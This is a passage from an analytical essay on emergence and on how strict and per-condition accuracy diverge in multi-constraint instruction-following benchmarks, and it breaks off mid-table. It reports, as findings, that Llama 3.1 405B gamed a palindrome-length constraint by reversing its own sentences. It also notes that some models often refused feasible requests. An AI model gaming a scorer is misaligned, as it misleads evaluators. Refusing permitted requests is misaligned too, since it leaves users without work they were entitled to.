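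Exact match might have created the clusters by itself, so Zhao and colleagues built a continuous counterpart. For each answer, they took the loss on every token and kept only the largest. Then they averaged these maximums over all m answers:

error = (1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ (−ln pᵢⱼ)

where pᵢⱼ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token j of answer i, with the correct earlier tokens already in place. Like exact match, this score depends on the weakest token, but it has no cut-off between right and wrong.

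Suppose three models each give 99% to four of the five tokens in an answer. The remaining token has one serious rival, so a model writes it correctly only if its probability is above 50%:

| Probability of the weakest token | Exact match | Average loss per token | Maximum token loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| 45% | 0 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.93 | 4.61 |

Exact match groups the 45% model with the 1% model, although the 45% model's probabilities are almost the same as the 55% model's. The maximum token loss is similar for the 45% and 55% models and much higher for the 1% model.

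A threshold makes clusters by turning a small difference between runs into a large one. The maximum token loss can't do this, because each token's loss is continuous in its probability, and so is the maximum of those losses. If runs still fall into two separate groups under this metric, their output probabilities must differ. Zhao and colleagues found that the clusters remained on the addition task but were less distinct on the counting task, where the failed runs were more spread out.

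Taking a logarithm can still exaggerate differences between very small probabilities. A token probability of 0.1% gives a loss of 6.9, and one of 0.0001% gives 13.8, although both are practically zero. The team therefore repeated the analysis with the lowest token probability in place of the largest loss, and the clusters remained. The score doesn't measure how much of each answer the failed runs got wrong. A run that is confidently wrong about one digit out of forty gets the same maximum loss as one that is equally wrong about all forty.

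The team also found clusters in a pretrained language model. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random parameters, and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When MMLU made up 10% of the text, one cluster of runs scored near 0% on MMLU and the other scored 25% or more. The clusters also appeared in the loss, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B had no cluster of failed runs with the same mixture.

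A score near 0% on four-option questions is far worse than guessing. The runs in that cluster were failing to produce a valid answer, so this jump reflects learning the test's format. The team's grammar experiment is better evidence of a difference in ability. Models trained on examples that fitted two different rules had to turn a sentence like "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question. Most six-layer models moved the correct verb every time, while some always moved the first one ("Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"). These clusters also remained under a continuous metric.

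These results, from different seeds at a fixed size, show that a continuous metric doesn't always remove a jump. But they also support part of the opposing view, since the probability that a run succeeds changes gradually even though individual runs jump. Forecasting from that probability would take many runs at each size, which is too expensive for the largest models.

The experiments showed one sudden change with network size, when successful addition runs appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer. Someone who thinks ability grows gradually with size could reply that layers and heads come in whole numbers, so there is no network between two and three layers to test for a gradual change.

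### Jumps with model size

Berti and colleagues cite four BIG-Bench tasks against the metric argument because scores on them still jumped with model size under partial credit. The tasks cover arithmetic, the periodic table, French-to-English translation and transliteration into the phonetic alphabet. But partial credit does not make a score continuous, so a more convincing test would track the probability that each model gives to the reference answer. Without that test, the jumps on these tasks may be real, but this has not been proven.

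Their example of four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% has an emergence score of 8.5, far below the cut-off, but it also shows a weakness in that score. If the models had scored 5%, 5.5%, 6% and 90%, the typical change would be half a percentage point and the emergence score would be 170. The score therefore depends more on how flat the results are before the jump than on the size of the jump. This suits a definition of emergence in which small models' results don't predict the jump, but it makes the score a poor way to count large jumps.

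The metric explanation can also be tested on the example. If answers have five tokens and token errors are independent, exact-match scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% correspond to losses per token of 0.60, 0.46, 0.32 and 0.02. The loss falls by a factor of 1.3, then 1.4, then 15. With the exponent of the imaginary family in the previous section, the second model would need to be 1.7 times as big as the first, the third twice as big as the second, and the fourth about 230 times as big as the third. If the real fourth model were only ten times as big as the third, multiplication over tokens would not explain the jump. This calculation tests a jump better than a fixed cut-off does.

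*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports the result that best matches the usual definition. Researchers mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and trained models of increasing size on it. Accuracy on the biographies stayed near zero up to a certain model size, then rose quickly to above 60%. Berti and colleagues report that the transition also appears in the validation loss (the loss on text outside the training set), so neither exact match nor a threshold can have caused it.

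In the same experiments, the transition depended on the data. When biographies made up less than a critical share of the mixture, models learned almost none of the facts, even after thousands of repetitions. Someone who attributes jumps to the choice of metric could therefore reply that the researchers created the right conditions for one, just as Schaeffer and colleagues chose metrics that created jumps in vision networks. That is a fair point about how common such jumps are, but anyone who makes it accepts that they exist.

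In a larger 2025 study described by Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. They found no sharp transition with model size on any of the twelve benchmarks, and some performance curves fell as well as rose. But combining thousands of models with different training data would smooth out jumps that happen at different sizes in different families, so these results don't rule out sudden gains within a family.

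### Sudden learning in small transformers

Researchers can follow a jump step by step through training in very small models. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head on sequences of sixteen numbers. The model had to copy the first number, then give the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. The loss plateaued for many steps and then dropped suddenly. Accuracy rose at the same time, even though it was a per-condition score, averaged over the sixteen outputs.

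Loss is the continuous metric that the 2023 argument starts from, so a threshold can't explain this drop. But Gopalani and Hu also found that the network's attention changed gradually. Attention is the part of a transformer that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next output. The share of attention on the numbers that each output needs rose from near 0 to near 0.8, and much of the rise came while the loss was barely moving. The network learned faster when they multiplied the attention on the right positions by ten during training, and the plateau lasted longer when they weakened it.

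A defender of the metric explanation can therefore say that the loss was the wrong smooth score. But to calculate the better score, the researchers needed to know which inputs the correct solution uses. They knew this because they had designed the toy problem, but usually nobody knows it for an ability that no model has yet shown.

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue that a smooth loss can hide sudden gains. If a model learns a hundred skills, each in a single step but at different times, its average loss falls in a hundred small steps and looks smooth. To look for such steps, they trained a 9-million-parameter model to add three-digit numbers and grouped the output digits by how the loss on each had changed during training. The groups matched digit positions, but none consisted mainly of digits that require a carry. They then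 split each change in loss into contributions from different directions of movement in the model's parameters and grouped the digits again. In one of the new groups, 97% of the digits required a carry, and some groups showed sudden improvements that did not appear in the undivided loss.

This weakens an inference that people may draw from the 2023 graphs, because average token errors can fall steadily even if many underlying skills improve abruptly. The method is biased, however, because it searches for directions and groups in which learning is synchronised, and the team has tried it only on small models.

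Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, make a weaker case. They trained a 3.6-million-parameter model on Shakespeare, one character at a time, with five seeds. Around epochs 230 to 250, the average length of the correct words it generated rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters, and the variety of non-words peaked and then collapsed. The loss showed no such transition. Hong and Hong respond to the argument that sudden gains come from the choice of metric by noting that several continuous statistics shift together. But all of these statistics depend on sorting the generated strings into words that occur in the training text and strings that don't, and a string with one wrong letter usually counts as a non-word. Schaeffer and colleagues' model predicts a sudden change in the number of whole words even when the loss is smooth.

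All three studies look at changes during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also takes its examples of sharp transitions from single training runs, and leaves open which changes in behaviour reflect new internal mechanisms. Sudden learning could produce a jump as model size increases if larger models reach the drop earlier and developers stop training all sizes at the same point, but none of these experiments tests that.

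Some researchers think curves are the wrong evidence for emergence. Berti and colleagues cite an argument by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell that emergence requires a simpler internal mechanism that explains the behaviour, whether the score rises smoothly or suddenly. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, also argues that disputes over metrics and loss thresholds miss the nature of emergence, which he locates in the collective behaviour of the network. On these definitions, the 2023 argument could be right about every curve without settling whether the abilities are emergent.

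### Whether partial credit measures the ability

Much of the dispute depends on whether a score for digits or tokens measures the same ability as a score for whole answers. As Wei argued, it does not for a person who needs the sum of two numbers. A digit score can also fail to reflect how close an answer is, since answering 999 to 999 + 1 is off by only one but gets no digit right.

Partial credit can give researchers useful advance warning of an ability if the parts a model gets right depend on the same skill as the whole answer.

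A digit score, like the Brier score, means little until it is compared with what a model could score without the ability being tested. When Gopalani and Hu trained small transformers to add numbers of up to four digits, the models got only the leading digit of the five-digit answer right during the plateau. That digit is always 0 or 1. A model that gets it right and guesses the other four will get about 28% of all digits right without being able to add.

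On random three-digit sums, a model that adds every column correctly but never carries would get the units column right every time, the tens column 55% of the time and the hundreds column about half the time. Counting each column as a condition, its per-condition accuracy would be 68.5%. Its strict accuracy would be 30%, the share of sums that need no carry into the tens or hundreds. If a slightly larger model learns to carry, both scores go to 100%. Partial credit cuts the jump from 70 points to about 32 but can't remove it, because the ability to carry appeared all at once.

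Neither score shows what changed, because both combine sums that need a carry with sums that don't. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends grouping tasks by difficulty, using a continuous score and trying different prompts before claiming emergence. Here, grouping the sums by whether they need a carry would show where the change happened. On the sums that need a carry, the imaginary model gets about 55% of the columns right but no complete answers.

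## One to twelve constraints in a single request

Research on emergence usually keeps the task fixed and changes the model, but the gap between strict and per-condition accuracy is easier to study by keeping the model fixed and adding conditions to the task. Vasileva's comparison of fifteen models does this with the Constraint Saturation Evaluation benchmark, in which each request has one to twelve constraints and a program checks each one.

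Using programs as graders matters here because AI judges miss more failures as the number of conditions grows. Harada and colleagues graded the same answers to ten-instruction requests with both GPT-4o and programs. GPT-4o passed 65.7% of the answers, while the programs passed 21.3%.

### How the requests are built

The benchmark has 36 types of constraint. Some set the form of the whole answer, such as an exact number of words or paragraphs. Others ban a letter or require sentences in alphabetical order, a correct equation or a solved logic puzzle. To build a request with k constraints, the generator draws k types at random, fills in details such as the banned letter, shuffles the constraints and adds a topic. The details come from the same ranges at every k, so requests with more constraints don't get stricter word counts.

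Many random draws are impossible to satisfy, so a compatibility checker rejects them. Nine pairs of constraints can never be satisfied together, such as sentences that get steadily longer and sentences that alternate between short and long. Other draws are impossible only because of their specific details, such as an answer of exactly 50 words with six sentences of at least ten words each. The checker rejects about 32% of draws at four constraints, 82% at eight and 98% at twelve.

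The checker looks for known conflicts but doesn't write an answer that meets every constraint. Some long requests may therefore be practically impossible even though they passed the check, which would make strict accuracy at high k look worse than it is.

Errors in the checking programs compound just as model errors do. If a program wrongly fails 1% of correct conditions, a perfect answer to a twelve-constraint request passes only 89% of the time. An audit of an earlier version with 30 constraint types found that about 10% of the recorded failures were mistakes by the programs. In one case, a model wrote an essay without the letter "j", but the program failed it because the model had added a note saying that it avoided "j". Vasileva fixed most of these problems, but some remain in the programs that read ordering puzzles.

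The benchmark also contains 444 deliberately impossible requests. No model passed any of them, so the programs at least don't seem too lenient.

Vasileva checked whether longer requests do worse because they contain harder types of constraint. She compared how difficult each request's constraints were on their own and found no significant difference between lengths (p = 0.96). She also split the requests into thirds by difficulty. On single constraints, models passed 94% of the easiest third and 44% of the hardest, but with nine to twelve constraints, strict accuracy was about 1.5% for both groups. The second check is weak evidence, because multiplying enough pass rates below 100% brings any group's strict accuracy close to zero.

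The order of constraints had almost no effect, explaining less than 0.1% of the variation in pass rates at a given length. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura et al., 2026) did find that some models follow the first or last instructions better, but shuffling the constraints prevents any such effect from favouring particular types of constraint.

### The two curves

Vasileva fitted a curve to each score, averaged over the fifteen models:

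per-condition accuracy(k) = 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

strict accuracy(k) = e^(−0.376k) + 0.003

Each added constraint cuts per-condition accuracy by about 8% of its value and strict accuracy by about 31%. The fitted curves give these values:

| Constraints | Per-condition accuracy | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 69% |
| 2 | 66% | 47% |
| 4 | 56% | 23% |
| 8 | 41% | 5% |
| 12 | 29% | 1% |

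With one constraint, the two scores are the same by definition, and the measured value was 70.7%. They differ slightly in the first row because the curves were fitted separately. Measured strict accuracy was 5.7% at eight constraints and below 2% at eleven or more. The per-condition curve is especially accurate. When fitted to requests with up to eight constraints, it predicted the averages for nine to twelve to within 0.2 percentage points.

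If every model had kept its single-constraint pass rate and failed each constraint independently, compounding alone would have cut average strict accuracy from 71% with one constraint to about 15% with eight. The 15% comes from raising each model's pass rate to the eighth power and averaging the results. The actual average fell further, to 5.7%, because models also meet each constraint less often when there are more of them, which is combination failure. Vasileva describes the collapse as "pure multiplicative accumulation", but that leaves out the drop in pass rates.

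### Is it a phase transition?

Vasileva calls the collapse a phase transition. The term comes from physics, where it describes a sudden change of state at a critical point, as when water freezes. Computer scientists also use it for certain random logic puzzles, which go from almost always solvable to almost always unsolvable as the number of rules per variable passes a threshold.

The fitted strict curve has no such point, because an exponential falls by the same proportion at every step, whether at four constraints or at seven. The average drops below 50% before the second constraint. Vasileva acknowledges the difference from the logic puzzles and uses the term for the growing gap between the two scores, but multiplying any pass rate below 100% by itself produces a gap like that. I don't think the term fits the average of the fifteen models.

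Individual models might still have thresholds that don't show up in the average. Claude 4.7 Opus met 78% to 85% of constraints when requests had one to six constraints, but 54% when they had nine and 26.5% when they had eleven. If other models' accuracy starts to fall steeply at different numbers of constraints, averaging the models could produce a smooth curve. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* reports the same kind of steep fall in per-condition accuracy for two of three models tested with up to twenty instructions.

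*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes a similar mix in its review of IFScale, a benchmark that asks for up to 500 keywords in one report. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were nearly flawless up to a critical number of keywords and then declined quickly. Two other models declined linearly, and two more exponentially.

In an earlier version of the study, listed at the ICML 2026 conference, Vasileva reported that performance fell exponentially and then entered a second regime, levelling off at about 16%. With 36 constraint types instead of 30, the average no longer levels off, although ten of the fifteen models do better at twelve constraints than their fitted curves predict.

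The study's headline limit of five to six constraints varies by model. Strict accuracy falls below 50% at three constraints or fewer for twelve of the fifteen models, and at seven for GPT-5.5, the strongest. The limit also depends on the kind of condition. Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini lists of rules that each replaced one word with another, and found that it could handle about 37 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. That result uses per-condition accuracy, so it isn't directly comparable with the strict accuracy figures, but it suggests that models have no single limit on the number of instructions.

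*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, on requests containing between 10 and 160 rules. By 80 rules, no model produced a perfect answer, however the rules were formatted, so strict accuracy was zero. A model that met each rule 95% of the time, independently, would answer only 1.7% of 80-rule requests perfectly, so a score of zero at that length doesn't distinguish a model that meets most rules from one that meets few.

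### Gemini 3.1 Pro against Llama 3.1 405B

The clearest reversal in Vasileva's rankings is between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. Gemini's strict accuracy is 39.4% and Llama's is 12.4%, but Llama leads on per-condition accuracy, 46.4% to 42.1%.

As with GPT-5.4 Pro, part of the reversal comes from averaging over requests of different lengths, because long requests count more toward per-condition accuracy than toward strict accuracy. Gemini meets more constraints than Llama on requests with up to five constraints, and fewer on longer ones. Gemini leads 90.5% to 62.4% with one constraint and trails 17.9% to 37.3% with twelve.

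The published pass rates at each length make it possible to recalculate per-condition accuracy with other weights:

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Strict accuracy | 39.4% | 12.4% |
| Per-condition, every constraint counts equally | 42.1% | 46.4% |
| Per-condition, every length counts equally | 46.5% | 48.0% |
| Per-condition, every request counts equally | about 55% | about 51% |

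The last row is an estimate based on assumed request counts: about 360 with one constraint, 530 for each number of constraints from two to six, and 175 for each higher number. These counts roughly reproduce the study's totals. When both scores give every request the same weight, Gemini leads on both, and the reversal disappears.

Weighting also explains why DeepSeek V4 Pro scores exactly 22.4% on both metrics. When every request counts equally, its per-condition accuracy is about 33%, roughly 11 points above its strict accuracy, so the exact match is a coincidence. Vasileva instead attributes the match to formatting problems that made all constraints fail together.

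The weighting doesn't explain why Gemini's lead in strict accuracy is so large. If each model's failures were independent, the models' pass rates at each request length would give strict accuracies of about 24% for Gemini and 14% for Llama. So about 10 points of Gemini's 27-point lead come from doing better on short requests. The remaining 17 come mostly from Gemini's failures clustering in the same requests, which means it passes far more requests than it would if its failures were independent.

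Missing answer tags probably cause much of that clustering, because the programs graded Gemini's working notes whenever it left out the tags around its final answer. This lowers both of Gemini's scores, but it lowers per-condition accuracy more, because an answer that would have failed one constraint anyway can now fail most of them. Rescoring only the correctly tagged answers would show how much of the gap remains, but it would exclude more than half of Gemini's responses, and those may have been for the harder requests.

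The limit on output length also affects the rankings. Most models could write up to 4,096 tokens, including their reasoning, but Claude 4.7 Opus was allowed 16,384. With the smaller limit, it ranked tenth instead of second.

### Are the failures independent?

Vasileva argues that models fail different constraints almost independently, which would make strict accuracy approximately the product of the individual constraints' pass rates. Her evidence is the weak correlation between failures, which averages 0.067 and is within 0.05 of zero for 54% of constraint pairs.

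The strict scores don't fit the independence prediction, though. At eight constraints, the observed 5.7% is about 75 times the prediction from the average pass rate (0.407 to the eighth power, or about 0.08%). It is still nearly four times the 1.5% that comes from multiplying each model's own pass rate and then averaging, which removes the effect of pooling over models. The same calculation at other lengths gives a clearer picture:

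| Constraints | Observed strict accuracy | Predicted from each model's pass rates | Difference | Difference reported by Vasileva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.7% | 70.7% | 0 points | +26.4 points |
| 4 | 22.5% | 15.8% | +7 points | +14 points |
| 8 | 5.7% | 1.5% | +4 points | +4 points |
| 12 | 1.4% | 0.004% | +1.4 points | +1.0 points |

(The observed figure at four constraints comes from the fitted curve.)

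The last column contains an impossible result. With one constraint, there is nothing to multiply, so the independence prediction must equal the observed score and the difference must be zero. Vasileva reports a gain of 26.4 points, which implies a prediction of 44.3%. That is close to the models' pass rate across requests of all lengths, which is 42.8% if every check counts equally and about 45% if every constraint type does. Her baseline therefore seems to use pass rates pooled over all k. Models do better when they have fewer constraints to meet, so the pooled rates are too low for short requests and produce a large false gain.

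She also concludes that models approach independence by twelve constraints, because the gain over the predicted score shrinks to about one point. But the observed and predicted scores are both near zero at that point, so their difference must be small. The ratio between them grows as constraints are added. Models do about 1.4 times as well as predicted at four constraints, four times as well at eight and hundreds of times as well at twelve, although the last figure rests on a small number of perfect answers.

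How can failures be so weakly correlated and still have such an effect? Small correlations add up, because eight constraints form 28 pairs. One way to calculate this is the beta-binomial model, which Harada and colleagues also used to predict strict accuracy. It assumes that the pass rate varies from answer to answer around a mean p, which makes any two constraints in an answer correlated by some amount ρ. Then:

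strict accuracy = ∏ᵢ (p + i × r) / (1 + i × r), for i from 0 to k − 1, where r = ρ/(1 − ρ)

With p = 40.7%, k = 8 and ρ = 0.067, the formula predicts a strict accuracy of 0.48%, about six times the independence prediction. Applying it to each of the fifteen models and averaging raises the prediction from 1.5% to about 2.7%, about half of the observed 5.7%.

Stronger clustering of failures in some models could explain the rest. Vasileva calculated each correlation for every model and took the median, so a few models with strongly clustered failures would hardly affect the result. These models likely include those that often refuse feasible requests, such as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro, and the three that often left out the answer tags.

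Differences between requests can raise strict accuracy above the mean pass rate raised to the eighth power only if easy constraints tend to appear together or if something else, such as the topic, makes a whole request easier. If each constraint type had a fixed pass rate and the generator drew types purely at random, the average product of the eight pass rates could not exceed that figure. Random draws produce as many requests with eight hard constraints as with eight easy ones, and most requests contain a mixture. The compatibility checker might cause easy constraints to appear together, since it rejects most long combinations.

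Failures are far more correlated when models have to interpret images. In the ICML version of the study, Vasileva also asked ten models to select objects in computer-generated scenes under several constraints. The correlation between failures was 0.89, probably because a model that misreads the scene gets most of the constraints wrong. With a correlation that high, strict accuracy would stay close to per-condition accuracy.

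### What the correlations miss

Vasileva also takes the weak correlations as evidence that constraints don't interfere with each other. This doesn't follow, because the correlation measures only whether two constraints fail in the same answers, not whether adding one makes the other harder. Suppose a model always meets constraint A, and always meets constraint B unless the request also includes A, in which case it always fails B. A interferes completely with B, but their correlation is undefined because neither result varies when both are present.

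She also gets the direction of the correlation wrong when she argues that constraints that were easier to meet together would be negatively correlated. A negative correlation means that meeting one constraint goes with failing the other, so the pair passes less often than the product of the two pass rates. Finding almost no negative correlations is evidence against that kind of trade-off, but not against constraints helping each other.

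The test in *Instruction Stacking Collapse* is better for finding interference, because it compares how often a model follows two instructions together with how often it follows each one alone. About 12% of the pairs that could be satisfied together failed significantly more often than predicted, though that figure is slightly above the paper's confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always followed an instruction to write exactly five bullet points and one to include a section of assumptions when it got them separately, but it never followed both in the same answer. Purpura et al. also found instructions that conflict and instructions that help each other.

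Interference between specific pairs of instructions may still not be the main cause of the collapse. GPT-5-mini had the fewest conflicting pairs of the three models in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, but the steepest fall in per-condition accuracy. Increasing the total number of instructions seems to make each one harder to follow. This is compatible with Vasileva's emphasis on accumulation, though her correlations can't establish that accumulation is the cause.

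### Near misses and the constraints that fail first

The benchmark also gives each constraint a score between 0 and 1 for partial compliance. An answer with 48 words instead of 50 fails the word-count constraint but scores about 0.96. Vasileva subtracts the pass rate from the average of these scores and calls the difference the comprehension-maintenance gap. She interprets a large gap to mean the model understood the constraint but didn't keep to it throughout the answer.

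| Constraint | Pass rate alone | Pass rate over all lengths | Near-miss score over all lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a given word | 98% | 90% | 100% |
| Include given words | 98% | 80% | 82% |
| Exact number of bullet points | 99% | 67% | 70% |
| Exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% | 74% |
| Exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% | 60% |
| Start each sentence with the last word of the one before | 86% | 30% | 53% |
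| Every word within a length range | 82% | 47% | 97% |
| No word used twice | 47% | 28% | 79% |

With each added constraint, the pass rate for constraints on the answer's overall structure falls by about 7.3% of its single-constraint value, compared with about 3.6% for constraints on particular letters and words. Pass rates also tend to fall faster for constraints with a larger gap between score and pass rate, with a correlation of −0.584 between the gap and the slope. Vasileva suggests that models can easily make a single decision, such as whether to include a word, but lose track of requirements that apply to the whole text.

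Another explanation is that some constraints consist of smaller ones. "Every word must have between one and eight letters" sets a condition for each word, and the model passes only if every word meets it. A model that gets each word right 99% of the time, independently, would pass about 61% of 50-word answers, even though its near-miss score could be close to 99%. The gap between the two scores would then be the difference between per-condition and strict accuracy within a single constraint, and would not need an explanation based on comprehension.

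The near-miss score can also reward the wrong things. One request asked for seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Claude 4.7 Opus drafted sentences, counted words and revised, but finished with two of its three pairs of sentences off by one word, for a score of 0.33. Llama 3.1 405B copied its first three sentences in reverse order at the end and got full marks. Llama used this trick in 83% of the answers that passed this constraint.

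### Three attempted remedies

If strict accuracy collapses because small failure rates multiply, better organisation shouldn't help much, but extra attempts should. Vasileva tested three remedies on three models each and measured how many constraints it took to bring strict accuracy below 50%.

The first remedy was to tell models to plan before writing, with prompts of the same length but no planning step as a control. Planning made no consistent difference, and GPT-5.5's limit fell from eight constraints to seven. One possible reason is that two of the three models were already among the strongest in the study. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* found that having Claude Sonnet 4.6 reorganise a long list of instructions improved GPT-5-mini's per-condition accuracy by 11 percentage points but did not improve Sonnet's own. Even that gain would barely change strict accuracy. With twenty instructions,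 GPT-5-mini went from meeting 20% of them to meeting 32%, and at either rate it has almost no chance of meeting all twenty.

A larger output budget helped more than planning did. DeepSeek V4 Pro's limit rose from three constraints in the main test to five in the control condition, which had the larger budget. Some of its collapse in the main test was therefore due to running out of tokens.

In the self-correction test, the models could revise their own answers. DeepSeek gained 11.5 points of strict accuracy, GPT-5.5 gained 3.7 and Claude 4.7 Opus gained nothing. GPT-5.5's limit rose from seven constraints to eight, but it was also eight in the planning control, which had no correction, so the rise is weak evidence that self-correction raised the limit.

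The last remedy was to generate five answers and count the request as passed if any of them met every constraint. If a model passes a request with probability p, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five passes is:

1 − (1 − p)⁵

If attempts were independent, five of them would raise the pass rate by at most about 54 points, from 33% to 87%. The largest gains Vasileva observed were 22 points for GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus and 24 for Llama 4 Maverick, a little over two fifths of that maximum. The models almost always gave different answers across attempts, but they tended to fail the same requests.

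This result is also relevant to the clustering within answers. Vasileva treats independence between constraints and independence between attempts separately, and one doesn't imply the other. But if some requests are consistently hard for a given model and others consistently easy, that would explain both why retries help less than expected and why models satisfy all eight constraints more often than expected.

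Best of five also needs a way to recognise the good answer. The benchmark's programs can do this, and users could do the same if a program can check their constraints. For constraints that need judgement, such as keeping a formal tone, someone would have to read all five answers or rely on an AI judge.

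## Tasks that fail although each constraint gets no harder

In Vasileva's benchmark, per-condition accuracy declines as requests get longer, so strict accuracy falls both because models meet each condition less often and because there are more conditions to meet. In some other benchmarks, models reportedly meet each condition about as often in long requests as in short ones. If so, strict accuracy falls only because there are more chances to fail. But average per-condition accuracy can also stay flat because of how researchers select the tasks.

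### Earlier benchmarks with both scores

IFEval, a widely used benchmark from Google, reports both scores. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) wrote 541 prompts using 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. Their prompt-level accuracy is strict accuracy, and their instruction-level accuracy is per-condition accuracy. They also use "strict" in a second sense, for how literally the program reads an answer. Their "loose" scores count an instruction as followed if any of eight versions of the answer passes, including versions without asterisks or without the first line.

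GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the instructions and fully satisfied 76.9% of the prompts. Google's PaLM 2 Small followed 55.8% and satisfied 43.1%. The gap between each model's two scores is small because the average prompt has only 1.54 instructions, according to Purpura et al. Raising each model's instruction-level score to the power of 1.54 gives 76% and 41%, so compounding accounts for nearly all of the difference.

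*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measures strict and per-condition accuracy, which it calls hard and soft satisfaction rate, on requests with one to five constraints. Averaged over its 13 models, strict accuracy fell from 66% with one constraint to 35% with five, while per-condition accuracy fell from 66% to 54%. GPT-4 met 72.3% of the constraints in five-constraint requests. If its failures were independent, it would have fully satisfied about 20% of those requests, but it fully satisfied 61.9%.

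This is probably partly because a model can't fail some of FollowBench's constraints separately. In one category, each added "constraint" is another misleading example in the prompt, and the model either follows the right pattern or doesn't.

### ComplexIF: conversations with up to three constraints

ComplexIF, by Xu and colleagues, has 1,245 tasks checked by a program. Each is a conversation with four to ten user turns and one to three constraints. The opening message gives the first constraint, and later messages add any others. Only the final answer is scored, and it has to meet every constraint. The constraints come from IFBench, a benchmark that *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced after finding that most models overfit to a small set of constraint types.

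In one task, the user asks for a poem and then, two turns later, adds that the last word of each sentence must be the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 got two of the three links right but failed the task because it ended one sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light".

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the fourteen models, passing 48.4% of the tasks, and the average was 25.1%. The table shows the average pass rate for each number of constraints, k, with two predictions that assume a model meets each constraint independently. Both raise a rate for each model to the power of k and then average over the models. The first uses the model's pass rate on single-constraint tasks, and the second uses its per-condition accuracy on tasks of the same length.

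| Constraints | Per-condition accuracy | Strict accuracy | Predicted from single-constraint tasks | Predicted from tasks of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.4% | 33.4% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| 2 | 40.1% | 20.5% | 12.3% | 17.2% |
| 3 | 37.6% | 12.5% | 5.0% | 6.2% |

Per-condition accuracy doesn't fall as constraints are added, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from meeting several constraints jointly. They also found no effect of conversation length within this range, and models met constraints from the opening message as often as recent ones. (Much longer conversations may be different. Xu and colleagues cite *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of 50-turn conversations in which accuracy falls as the conversation grows.)

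Xu and colleagues describe the fall in strict accuracy as roughly multiplicative, and each added constraint does leave about 61% of the previous score. Models pass multi-constraint tasks considerably more often than they would if failures were independent. In that case, each added constraint would leave only about 33% to 40% of the previous score, the rate at which models meet an individual constraint.

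The comparison between models also suggests that failures on different constraints are not independent. If they were, a model that passes a share q of single-constraint tasks would pass q³ of three-constraint tasks, so it would keep a share q² of its original score. Claude Opus 4.6 would keep 17% and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, the weakest model, would keep 3%. They kept 38% and 26%. Twelve of the fourteen models kept between a quarter and two fifths, and the two Gemini models kept about half. If failures were independent, weak models would have lost a much larger share of their score than strong ones, and that mostly didn't happen.

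ComplexIF therefore shows no sign of combination failure, which would push strict accuracy below the prediction from single constraints. Harada and colleagues did find that kind of failure in requests with up to ten instructions. In ComplexIF, strict accuracy is above that prediction because models pass individual constraints more often in the longer tasks and because failures cluster in the same tasks. Xu and colleagues found that the clustering adds 3.0 points for two constraints and 6.0 for three, and attribute it to differences in difficulty between tasks. In a subset of 1,168 tasks, 36% were solved by none of the fourteen models and 4% by all of them.

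### How 90% per item becomes 12% per task

The other half of ComplexIF has 1,471 tasks with rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no items such as whether the answer keeps a playful tone or admits that the model's knowledge is out of date. Programs check about a fifth of the 10,003 items and AI judges check the rest. Models met 90.6% of the items, a far higher share than of the program-checked constraints.

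If a model meets each item 90% of the time and failures are independent, its strict accuracy is 53% on tasks with six items and 12% on tasks with twenty. To get half of the twenty-item tasks entirely right, it would have to meet each item 96.6% of the time.

The measured scores fall more slowly than this:

| Rubric items | Tasks | Items met | Strict accuracy | Independence prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
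| 1–3 | 215 | 87% | 76% | 73% |
| 4–6 | 526 | 92% | 72% | 65% |
| 7–9 | 470 | 93% | 65% | 55% |
| 10–14 | 236 | 89% | 42% | 26% |
| 15–20 | 24 | 84% | 28% | 9% |

The prediction uses each model's share of items met and the average number of items in the group. Grouping tasks by size removes most of the distortion from mixing short and long tasks, but strict accuracy is still above the prediction in every row, and the ratio of strict accuracy to the prediction grows with task length. That fits with failures clustering in difficult tasks. The judges may add to the clustering, because each one grades all of a task's judged items in a single call, so one misreading could affect several verdicts. The last row includes only 24 tasks.

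### MathIF: strict accuracy falls while per-condition accuracy rises

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, found a stronger version of the pattern. Their benchmark, MathIF, adds constraints to maths problems, such as writing in capital letters or ending with a set phrase. They tested 23 models trained for mathematical reasoning on 140 questions each with one, two and three constraints. These are the averages, with the independence prediction based on each model's per-condition accuracy at the same length:

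| Constraints | Per-condition accuracy | Strict accuracy | Independence prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
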